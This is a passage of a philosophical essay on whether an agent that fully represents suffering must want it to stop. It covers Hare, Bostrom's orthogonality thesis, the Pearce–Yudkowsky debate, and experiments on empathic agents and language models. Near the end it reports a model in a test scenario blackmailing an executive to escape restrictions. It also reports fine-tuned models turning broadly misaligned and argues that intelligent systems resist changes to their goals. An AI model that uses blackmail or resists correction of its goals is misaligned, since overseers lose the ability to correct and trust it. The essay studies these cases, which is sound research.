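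A defender can reply that the doctors did not fully represent the pain. In most of the 80 studies reviewed by Kate Seers and colleagues (2018), health professionals rated patients' pain lower than the patients themselves did. But the acupuncturists may have given low ratings because they knew that acupuncture needles don't hurt much. In that case the inexperienced group were less accurate, even though they reacted more strongly.

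The other reply is much better here. A nurse who changes a burn patient's dressings wants him to suffer as little as possible, but she also wants to prevent an infection. If she could do the same job painlessly, she would. Her calmness counts against the view that full representation must involve a strong feeling, because she may know exactly how bad the pain is. Hare can accept that she is calm if a preference is a disposition to choose, and her willingness to use an anaesthetic is good evidence that she is disposed to choose less suffering for him.

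### When the replies explain something

Each of the two replies is right about some people, but together they can protect the argument from any evidence. If an observer proves that he knows what someone is suffering, the defender can say that another preference outweighed his wish for it to stop. If he shows no sign of such a wish, the defender can say that he can't have known. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance what would count as full knowledge and what would reveal an outweighed preference.

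A test of whether an observer fully represents another person's suffering can't depend on what the observer wants. Hare's remark that anyone without a sufficiently intense preference has not fully represented the situation fails this condition. A better test would give each observer the same shock that the other person was about to receive, then check whether the observer's estimate of that person's pain matched the person's own rating. Even this test isn't easy to pass. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who don't feel pain when they see others in pain tended to rate their own pain as worse than another person's, even when the information about the shock was identical. If cruel observers simply fail to represent the suffering fully, as a defender of the argument might reply, then observers should want the pain to stop more as their estimates improve. If sadistic people with accurate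 estimates were as cruel as those with poor ones, the defender would have to give up this reply or make it true by definition.

To show that a preference was outweighed, we have to identify what outweighed it and see what happens without it. The nurse passes this test when she reaches for the anaesthetic. The volunteers who watched an unfair player in pain would pass if a fine satisfied them equally. The sadist is more difficult because he enjoys the pain itself, so we can't remove the pain without spoiling his enjoyment. But we could tell him afterwards that his victim had been acting. If he had an outweighed wish for the pain to stop, he should be partly relieved that there was no pain. If he is only disappointed, we have no reason to think that he had the wish.

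None of this tests Hare's principle directly, since his observers need only have a preference about a hypothetical case. A version of Buckels's white-noise game could test it more directly. A student would choose the strength of a blast before a coin toss decided whether he or his opponent received it. The researchers would tell him that the opponent had taken a drug that made loud noise unbearable, and that he would have to take it himself if he lost the toss. He would still have his own past and character, but he couldn't rely on being less sensitive to noise than his opponent.

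If the student understood all this and didn't mind at all how strong the blast would be if he lost the coin toss, Hare would have a serious problem. More likely, even a sadistic student would choose a weak blast or none. But prudence would explain that choice as well as Hare's argument does, because the student has a real chance of being the one who suffers.

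## Whether an artificial intelligence that models suffering would want it to stop

Even a callous person has a brain much like his victim's, so when people want another's pain to stop, it is hard to tell whether they want this because of what they know or because of the biology they share with the sufferer. An artificial intelligence might know as much about pain as any person without that biology.

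The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an artificial intelligence that models suffering need not care about it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system with far more of this skill than any human might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

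If fully representing suffering entails preferring that it stop, then no system could fully understand suffering and be indifferent to it, which would be an important exception to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom considered the similar suggestion that some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and denied that this would refute his thesis. A system might grasp the facts but have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be brilliant at planning but lack the faculty for grasping them. *the domain of orthogonality*, an online reply to Bostrom, argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the range of possible minds. How much they ruled out would depend on how strongly they motivated and how much intelligence it took to discover them. Hare's conditional preference would rule out very little, since a system could want relief if it were the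 sufferer and still treat everyone else as it liked.

### Pearce and Yudkowsky

David Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to theories of rational choice posted on the forum LessWrong. Pearce is a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, founded the forum and has long warned that advanced systems could destroy humanity.

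One of the FAQ's examples of a rational chooser was Jane, who picks a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational because she let her mild preference for a burger outweigh a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), an archive of Pearce's comments, also contains his example of Jill, a slave-owner considering spending her savings. She can't now feel the wish she will have as a pensioner not to be destitute, but she would be irrational to ignore it. Pearce thought it equally arbitrary for her to ignore her slaves' wish to be free because she can't feel it. This is close to Hare's move from tomorrow's dental patient to somebody else, and it has the same weak point, which is that Jill will become the pensioner but will never become one of her slaves.

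Pearce and Yudkowsky discussed a paperclip maximiser, Yudkowsky's standard example of a system with an alien goal, which does whatever will lead to the most paperclips. Pearce at first pictured a creature whose brain someone had rewired to find paperclips supremely valuable. Yudkowsky replied that the machine needn't feel anything. It predicts how many paperclips each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected number. It decides whether to alter its own program in the same way. Yudkowsky said such a system could completely and accurately model creatures that feel pleasure and pain without feeling either itself.

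Pearce answered that a system which only predicts behaviour has missed part of reality. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) presents the same view and describes what it is like to be another subject as being as much a property of the natural world as the mass of an electron. Pearce called a system that understands experiences as well as physical facts a full-spectrum superintelligence. Anyone who isn't "profoundly disturbed by torture", he wrote, "simply hasn't understood it". He thought that a paperclip maximiser could not keep its goals unchanged once it discovered what agony is like.

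Yudkowsky wanted to know how this change would come about. There would have to be some stage at which "a fact grabs control of a mind", whatever the mind's design, and changes what it does. He also presented Pearce's side with a challenge. Suppose that a system can answer three questions:

1. How many paperclips would a given action lead to?
2. Which plans would lead to unusually many paperclips, if someone followed them?
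3. Which possible minds would be good at answering questions like these?

These are all questions of fact. If a system can answer them, an engineer can connect the answers to a robot arm and build a paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to say which of these facts a superintelligence could not know.

Pearce accepted that a machine could represent suffering well enough to predict it without wanting it to stop. In a comment preserved on HedWeb, he worries that "narrow" superintelligences might turn cows and humans into paperclips without any insight into what they were doing. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that this kind of representation would not protect anyone, but they disagreed about whether a system that also knew what agony is like would want it to stop.

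In an earlier essay, "Sympathetic Minds" (2009), Yudkowsky suggested why people struggle to imagine a mind that understands others without sympathy. Humans predict each other largely by using their own brains as models, so someone who wonders how a burn victim will react starts by imagining a burn. People also evolved to feel sympathy, which makes them hurt when others hurt, because it helped their ancestors get along with relatives and allies. A machine with a different history might neither use itself as a model nor feel sympathy. It could predict the burn victim's reaction from a theory of the parts, as an engineer predicts how a bridge will behave.

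### Would understanding a paperclip-lover make us want paperclips?

One commenter parodied Pearce by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips simply hasn't understood their appeal. Yudkowsky made a serious version of this objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who fully understands an experience acquires the motive that is part of it.
2. There could be a conscious creature that experiences paperclips as supremely desirable.
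3. So anyone who fully understood that creature would want paperclips above everything else.

Few people will accept the conclusion. We could avoid it by saying that humans would never fully understand such a creature, but then we would understand it no better than it understands us.

Pearce accepts the first step, so he has to reject the second. He asked, "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" Hedonic tone is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A creature that feels bliss at the sight of paperclips could in principle get it from something else. Understanding the creature would therefore give us a motive to create bliss, but not to make paperclips.

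This reply covers a creature that enjoys paperclips, but not one that wants them without enjoying them. Another commenter mentioned obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to do things that may give them no pleasure. Pearce himself supplied better evidence against his view when he told Yudkowsky that stimulating the brain's dopamine system while disabling certain opioid pathways can produce desire without pleasure, and that heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire. If so, a mind could want paperclips without any pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and could share another's bliss without gaining a motive from it. Pearce would have to say that agony differs from bliss in this respect.

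Pearce also tried to imagine a mind that felt pleasure and pain but had a separate sense of the value of paperclips. He asked how it would choose between them, and admitted that he was "floundering". A commenter suggested that it would depend on how much weight the mind gave to each. If it cared a million times more about paperclips than about pleasure, its feelings would have little effect on what it did.

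Pearce's question about what can matter is ambiguous. He may be right that nothing is good or bad for anyone in a world without feeling. But a machine can rank plans by how many paperclips they would produce even if nothing matters to it in that sense, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without caring whether it wins.

Hare would have less trouble with the parody. He could accept that if I fully understand the paperclip-lover, I now want paperclips for the case where I am that creature, but this gives me no reason to start making them. The preference would count only when I made a moral judgement affecting the creature, and I would then have to weigh it against everyone else's preferences. A strong enough love of paperclips might still outweigh the wishes of a whole city, unless we assume, as Elstein does, that each individual's preferences add up to the same total.

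### Is the dispute only about the word "understand"?

One participant told a defender of Pearce that the two sides disagreed only about the meaning of "understanding". Another said that understanding someone's agony could mean predicting what it will make him do, predicting this and knowing what it feels like, or doing both and also caring about it.

If Pearce's definition includes caring, he is right by definition, but we can't infer from this what a machine would do. Hare's use of "fully" raised the same difficulty. But Pearce had a more substantial claim in mind. He replied that someone who wants to know what it is like to be a bat wants more than a formal model of how bats behave. He and his critics disagreed about whether a mind could know what agony feels like and not care. Pearce doubted that this idea was even intelligible, because "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience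 itself".

The argument would settle the matter for machines only if two things were true. One is that feeling agony always brings some motive to end it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and gives him no wish to be rid of it. Many people would refuse to call this pain, and Hare wouldn't call it suffering, so Pearce could reasonably insist that agony always brings such a motive.

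Another premise is that nobody can know all the facts about agony without feeling some of it. This is harder to defend when the observer is a machine, which might represent a feeling using a different feeling, or something that isn't a feeling at all. Jefferson's argument that people can think of a feeling as "like this" only while having some of it applies to human concepts. A machine without those concepts would lack one way of thinking about agony, but it might know the same facts in another way.

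Yudkowsky tried to explain why Pearce's view is so tempting. He thinks the desirability we find in happiness is how we experience an instruction in our own brains, roughly "get more of this", without recognising it as an instruction. When we imagine another mind that understands happiness, we imagine it with the same instruction, and so we imagine it obeying. This doesn't refute Pearce, since a tempting view can be true, but he still has to explain how the instruction would get into a mind that was only trying to predict us.

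### Psychopaths and the egocentric illusion

A participant called Shminux thought that psychopaths were a counterexample to Pearce's claim, because they know what others feel and use this to exploit them. The evidence on real offenders is more mixed. Pearce agreed that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer, and may even predict them better than they can predict themselves. But he thought that psychopaths were still wrong about the world, because we all have the illusion of being at the centre of the universe and they are especially badly deceived by it. In his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce describes human "mind-reading" as biased and selective. He says that these biases helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be free of them.

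Pearce thought that sadists also misrepresent what they see. The victim's panic triggers the release of opioids in the sadist's brain, which make his representation of the panic pleasant, although the panic itself isn't. Pearce compared this to stimulating someone's brain so that he finds everything funny, even his own child drowning.

But a sadist can enjoy his victim's panic without being mistaken about how it feels to her. Scheler's cruel man enjoys it because he knows that it is unpleasant for her. Selfish people needn't be mistaken either. A man can want his own headache cured before anyone else's without believing that he is at the centre of the universe.

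The egocentric illusion is even less relevant to a paperclip maximiser. As a commenter pointed out, such a machine would climb out of a vat of acid to keep making paperclips, but it would accept its own destruction if that led to more paperclips. It gives itself no special importance, so it has no egocentric bias to lose. It is impartial between itself and others because it values neither for its own sake.

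Pearce's other model for a full-spectrum mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He wrote that mirror-touch synaesthetes can't run slaughterhouses or death camps. He thought that a being who felt everyone's pain as its own could not wantonly hurt anyone, because that would be like hurting itself.

It is doubtful that an artificial intelligence that models suffering would want it to stop. A commandant with the condition could run a death camp from an office with no windows, where he wouldn't see the prisoners' pain. Like Ruphurt with the pain in his own leg, he could get what he wanted without helping anyone else. A machine might escape even more easily, because if seeing people in pain caused it pain, it might be able to delete the connection between the two. Shminux added that a sensible designer of a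 paperclip maximiser would separate its model of humans from the part that sets its goals, so that the model could never interfere with those goals.

### Sufferers inside the model

An artificial intelligence's model of a suffering person might itself be able to suffer. A commenter, Kawoomba, argued that a superintelligence could predict a person in pain almost perfectly by running a program that did everything the person's brain does. If that program suffered as the person does, part of the machine would be in pain. When part of a human brain produces pain, we say that the person is in pain, so perhaps we should say that the machine is in pain too.

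One reply was that accurate prediction doesn't always require copying. Goodstein sequences are lists of whole numbers that can grow enormous, but every one eventually reaches zero, so a program can give the correct final term by printing zero without working through the rest. Similarly, a machine might predict that a man with a burnt hand will scream without experiencing anything like his pain. But there may not always be a shortcut, and according to the same reply, a paperclip maximiser might well contain simulations that feel, since it would have no reason to avoid creating them.

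Suppose the machine does contain a simulated man in agony, begging for the relief he wants. The part of the machine that makes plans records his begging, uses it to predict how real people will behave, and goes on choosing whatever leads to the most paperclips. Kawoomba said the pain would exist whether or not it guided the machine's actions, and this seems right. But only pain that affects the planning can change what the machine does. Another participant compared the machine to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which will not change direction to avoid someone's head.

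Simulating a man's suffering in more detail makes it more likely that he really suffers, but it doesn't make the machine simulating him any more likely to care. This is awkward for anyone who expects concern to follow from sufficiently detailed representation. A machine that repeatedly simulated torture in complete detail to improve its predictions might create much more suffering than one with a cruder model.

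Pearce doesn't think an ordinary digital computer could contain such a sufferer. He says nobody knows how brains combine many separate processes into a single experience, but he believes digital computers can't do it. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he looks forward to a full-spectrum superintelligence that develops from humans who rewrite their own genes and use narrow artificial intelligence as a tool. If he is right about digital computers, his argument might reassure us about enhanced humans but not about those computers, which could predict agony without knowing what it is like.

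### Moral knowledge without moral motives

A superintelligence that felt nothing might still work out that torture is wrong. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) examines whether knowing this would make it behave well. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system better than humans at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should be able to see that making only paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other.

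Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goal of making paperclips, but adopting a different goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason not to change.

This explains why the system would not choose to become kinder, but it doesn't show that its goals would stay the same. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a system that keeps learning might change its values by accident. But accidental changes could go in any direction, so they give no particular reason to expect compassion.

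Olle Häggström built another argument on three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that it is possible to know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim moral internalism, and Hare held a strong version of it. Together, the claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would discover what is right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the first claim, known as moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks that moral realists are less likely to be internalists.

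Dung argues that even if all three claims are true, they don't make the machine safe. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement. Dung cites Hare's own suggestion that people sometimes use "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, without endorsing what they say.

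Dung's reply also applies to Hare's second premise if we treat that premise as true by definition. If a machine has no preference about a prisoner's pain, we can say that it has not *fully* represented the pain, but saying so will not change how it treats the prisoner.

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in the way engineers build current systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and engineers can train it with many different rewards. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung infers that the reward determines the system's final goal. This may not follow, since a system could learn to do well in training while pursuing something else, but that possibility gives no reason to expect its goal to be compassionate. Dung leaves open whether every reward could train a system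 to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour. A system might find it useful to behave well, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these were either insufficient or unlikely to occur in a highly intelligent system unless its designers deliberately arranged for them.

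### Hare's premises applied to a machine

Hare's argument starts from an observer who thinks of the sufferer as "I", which in his view already involves siding with what the sufferer wants. A chatbot can use the word "I" fluently because it has learned from human text, but this doesn't show that anything in the system favours whoever the word refers to. A paperclip maximiser would need some way of representing itself, because it has to identify which machine its commands will move. It would also protect that machine, but only as a means of making paperclips. Bostrom points out that most goals are easier to achieve for a system that continues to exist.

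Suppose engineers offer to give the machine the sick prisoner's body, memories and wishes, and put it to work on the railway for a day. It correctly predicts that it would want the day to end. According to conditional reflection, it should now want the day to end in that case, but it still wants as many paperclips as possible in that case. Bostrom argues that intelligent systems will generally try to prevent changes to their final goals, because after the change they would do less to achieve what they want now. The machine would therefore regard its future wish for rest much as Lebon's liberal regards his future racist views. It would be like the man who was merely indifferent to the prisoner's day, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, engineers could in principle build such an observer.

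Hare could answer that this machine isn't really using "I", and Rabinowicz could call it irrational, but neither answer would make it less capable. Bostrom illustrates this with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Whether or not this preference is irrational, he could be extremely good at planning how to get what he wants.

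The machine would also have to make moral judgements. A machine that wrote "I ought not to send him out" and sent the prisoner out anyway would be like an amoralist who had learned to talk about morality. Designers could try to build a machine that judges in Hare's sense by having it act only on prescriptions it accepts for every position, including the prisoner's. They would also have to decide how it should combine several people's preferences, because Hare's method doesn't reliably add them up.

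The table shows what each design would want if it modelled the prisoner's suffering as fully as it could.

| Design | What it would want |
|---|---|
| Feels nothing and maximises paperclips | Nothing about the suffering, even in the case where it is the prisoner |
| Maximises paperclips and contains a simulated prisoner who suffers | The simulated prisoner wants relief, but the machine's choices stay the same |
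| Feels pain and cares about itself | To avoid its own pain and, if conditional reflection is true, for the suffering to stop in the case where it is the prisoner |
| Feels pain, cares about itself and makes moral judgements | For the actual prisoner to stay in camp, if conditional reflection is true and other preferences don't outweigh his |
| Feels others' pain as its own | For the feeling to stop, which might lead it to help or to look away |
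| Copies a human brain | Probably whatever the original person would want |

Hare's full argument applies only to the fourth design, and possibly to a copy of someone who reasons as Hare recommends. Bostrom warns that copying a brain, or later enhancing the copy, could corrupt the motives the copy inherits. Even a perfect copy of a kind person would not be evidence for Hare's or Pearce's view, because its concern for the prisoner might come from the original person's character rather than from what it knew about suffering.

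A machine that wanted suffering to stop would not necessarily be safe. In comments preserved on HedWeb, Pearce said that even a full-spectrum superintelligence might turn us into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. He put the probability at more than one in a million, but added that this was "not saying much". Hare's version offers some protection, because his observer has to take on all the sufferer's preferences, not just the wish for relief. A machine that reasoned this way would have to count the prisoner's wish to get home alive, whereas one that cared only about ending his pain could do so by killing him.

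## Experiments on artificial agents that represent another's distress

Researchers have built agents that can detect another agent's bad state, and have tested whether these agents do anything about it. The agents are simpler than a paperclip maximiser, which nobody has built. Researchers have also tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about suffering.

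### Feeding a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained agents whose basic goal was homeostasis, or keeping an internal state such as energy within healthy bounds. The simplest of their three environments copies experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is High or Low. At each step without food, an agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can choose EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

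Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

- **None:** it observes only its own energy, and its reward depends only on that.
- **Cognitive empathy:** it also observes the Partner's energy, but its reward is the same as before.
- **Affective empathy:** it doesn't observe the Partner's energy, but its reward depends partly on it.
- **Full empathy:** it observes the Partner's energy, and its reward depends partly on it.

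A later version, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gives the reward in more detail. Each agent has a "drive", which measures how undesirable its present state is. The drive is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, when energy is High, and −ln(0.05), or about 3.00, when it is Low. The Possessor's reward at each step is the amount by which its drive falls, multiplied by a constant, which we can take to be 1. Under affective and full empathy, half of the Partner's drive counts towards the Possessor's own:

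D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, neither drive changes and the reward is 0. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, which would raise its drive by 2.94. Without the coupling, the expected reward for passing is therefore −0.29. The coupling adds 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 for the Partner's recovery, which raises the expected reward to 1.18. The table gives the expected reward for the next step in three situations.

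| Situation | EAT, uncoupled | PASS, uncoupled | EAT, coupled | PASS, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor High, Partner Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | +1.18 |
| Both Low | +2.94 | 0 | +2.94 | +1.47 |
| Both High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |

An uncoupled Possessor always does better by eating. If both agents are hungry, a coupled Possessor does best by feeding itself first and then its Partner.

In 20 training runs for each condition, Possessors with affective or full empathy kept both agents going for long periods, while those with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely did. The same pattern appeared in two environments where agents had to move to fetch food. In one, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move, and a coupled agent sometimes carried food back to it.

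The design made it almost inevitable that cognitive empathy would fail. Observing the Partner's energy added nothing to the Possessor's reward, and a Possessor that kept itself fed lost no reward when its Partner starved, ending the episode. The experiment illustrates the Humean view of motivation, but it can't refute those who reject it, because the designers fixed what the agent would pursue before it learned anything.

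In the affective condition, the Possessor had a motive to help its Partner but received no information about whether the Partner was hungry, and fed it far more often than necessary. This counts against a reply Pearce might make, that the coupling is simply what it takes to represent hunger fully. The Possessor with cognitive empathy knew when its Partner was hungry but had no motive to help.

In the 2025 version, agents also had to infer each other's states from outward signs. A fixed function turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same inference to the Partner. Hare likewise thought we learn about other people's states by relying on their similarity to us. The next table shows how many steps both agents survived, on average, when the Possessor used these inferences and had to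 carry food to a trapped Partner.

| How the Possessor used the inferred state | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Observed it | 342 | 295 |
| Had its reward tied to it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Learning to read the Partner's expressions made little difference unless the Possessor's reward also depended on what it read. Even a Possessor that had never learned to read expressions kept its Partner alive much longer if its reward depended on its meaningless guesses. Results without this learning varied widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man could not fully explain them.

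Even a coupled Possessor might not want its Partner fed for the Partner's sake. It had no other way to lower its drive, like the students in Batson's experiment who had to keep watching Elaine. Suppose it had a third action that permanently cut the link. With the Possessor High and the Partner Low, cutting the link would lower its drive by 1.50 and carry an expected penalty of 0.29, for a reward of about 1.21. That is slightly more than the reward for passing the food, and the Possessor would never have to pass food again.

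### What language models know about animals and what they do

A language model's knowledge of animal suffering stays roughly fixed when only its instructions change, so researchers can see whether its conduct changes anyway.

Most early tests looked at what models write. In AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues introduced in 2025, models answer questions about various kinds of harm to animals, and another model grades the answers. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave models 1,003 statements that discriminated against animals because of their species, and had them label each as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. According to a summary in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), the models could recognise speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. This is only indirect evidence about suffering, since a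 model could represent a goose's suffering and still label it acceptable to call geese meat animals.

Brazilek and colleagues tested the conduct of ten models by having them act as travel agents. In one of thirteen scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The model can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five options that don't harm animals, such as a flamenco show. Across all scenarios, an agent booking at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, did so 19% of the time.

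The researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to the user's request, so these low scores don't show indifference to animals. A human travel agent who hated bullfighting might still book it for a customer who seemed to want it. In the more informative second half of the experiment, the researchers told the same models that they worked for a company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The models then avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often, although the new instructions contained no information about how bulls feel in the ring.

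### Animals in the tractor's path

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. Driving over a rock damaged the tractor and used up 10 units. Every model avoided almost all the rocks, so they evidently understood the controls.

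Each model worked 30 shifts under each of two briefings. Both told it to act as though the shift was real. The morality briefing added that the team's score would depend partly on whether the model conducted itself as a moral agent, without saying what that meant. Neither briefing mentioned animals. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal in their path. (The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 17.8% of encounters under the morality briefing, but its other run wasn't comparable.)

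| Model | Morality briefing | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

In its notes to itself under the morality briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "a living creature" that a moral agent would avoid harming, but under the neutral briefing it called the pig "just an obstacle". DeepSeek V3.1 considered in its notes whether it was supposed to avoid animals, wrote that the neutral briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove on.

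Most of the models generally spared the animals only when the briefing prompted them to make moral judgements. This seems to fit Hare's view better than Pearce's, but the models may just have been pursuing a score. When the researchers told two of them that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6%, and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5% to 0.4%.

Written reasoning made a large difference only in some conditions. Under the morality briefing, Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of animals with reasoning and 94.3% without it. Under the neutral briefing, it drove over 98.4% with reasoning and 100% without it, which suggests that reasoning alone does not lead a model to spare the animals.

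The models may have had a preference against killing that was sometimes outweighed by the need to save fuel, but this cannot explain every case, because some models ran over animals even when swerving used no fuel. Sonnet 5's behaviour does fit this explanation. Under the morality briefing, it ran over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when swerving used 8.

A defender can also say, as Jefferson might, that under the neutral briefing the models knew about the pig's pain but never brought it to mind. HarvestBench can't rule this out, because the models were told only that a pig was ahead. It would test the argument better if both briefings included the same vivid description of what a tractor does to a pig that survives the collision.

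### Training that changes a model's apparent aims

Instructions can both change what a model tries to do and draw its attention to suffering. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's behavior even if none of the examples mention suffering.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and told a bored user to try taking expired medicines. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues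 call this emergent misalignment.

They also trained some comparison models on secure code, and others on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither group showed similar misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned.

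Training GPT-4o on bad code probably didn't erase its knowledge that an overdose is unpleasant. If that knowledge remained, the model's advice became crueller while its knowledge of suffering stayed the same, but the experiment didn't measure this. The bad advice may also imitate a malicious character rather than reflect the system's preferences.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to measure empathy. They fine-tuned seven language models on personality questionnaires answered as an extremely manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person would answer them, then tested the models on different questionnaires and moral dilemmas. The table shows average scores for the untrained models and two of the trained groups. Scores in the first two rows are out of 5, and a lower score in the second row means taking more pleasure in other people's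 pain.

| | Before training | Manipulative | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding others' feelings | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' pain | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Endorsed harm that both duty and consequences count against | 22.3% | 54.0% | 50.2% |

A critic of the argument would predict this pattern, with understanding unchanged and willingness to harm more than doubled. But the first row is a poor measure of understanding, because it shows how strongly the models agreed with statements about being good at understanding people, after training that had taught them to answer questionnaires in character. A test of whether they could still tell how other people felt would have been much more useful.

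Training can also make a model's answers more compassionate. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on a few thousand invented documents that portrayed concern for animals as normal good practice. The model scored 76.8% on ANIMA, a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. After 5,000 more training examples unrelated to animals, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%.

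That later training presumably didn't teach the first model that animals suffer less. But ANIMA gives credit both for acknowledging evidence of sentience and for recommending kinder actions, so the score mixes knowledge with concern. *Assert, don't describe* separates them better by pairing each question with two possible answers that share most of their vocabulary. Both acknowledge the concern for animals, but only one favors the animals, while the other might accept the harm for the sake of some benefit. A model that prefers the second answer can't have missed the welfare concern entirely.

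### Another speaker's distress inside the model

Researchers can also look for representations of distress inside a model and alter them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, which developed it. They had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions and found a pattern of internal activity, or vector, for each. They could then strengthen or weaken a vector while the model was working and see what changed.

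In one test, the model played an office assistant called Alex that was facing restrictions on what it could do. It read an email in which Kyle, the executive responsible for the restrictions, begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. The "desperate" vector became much more active as the model read this email, and stayed active while Alex reasoned about its own situation and decided to blackmail Kyle. In a similar scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time, and strengthening the vector made blackmail more common.

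The model apparently represented Kyle's desperation and then took advantage of it. But this is only one transcript, and the experiment doesn't show that the representation of *Kyle's* desperation caused the blackmail. Strengthening the vector probably made the model write Alex as a desperate character, who would be more likely to resort to blackmail.

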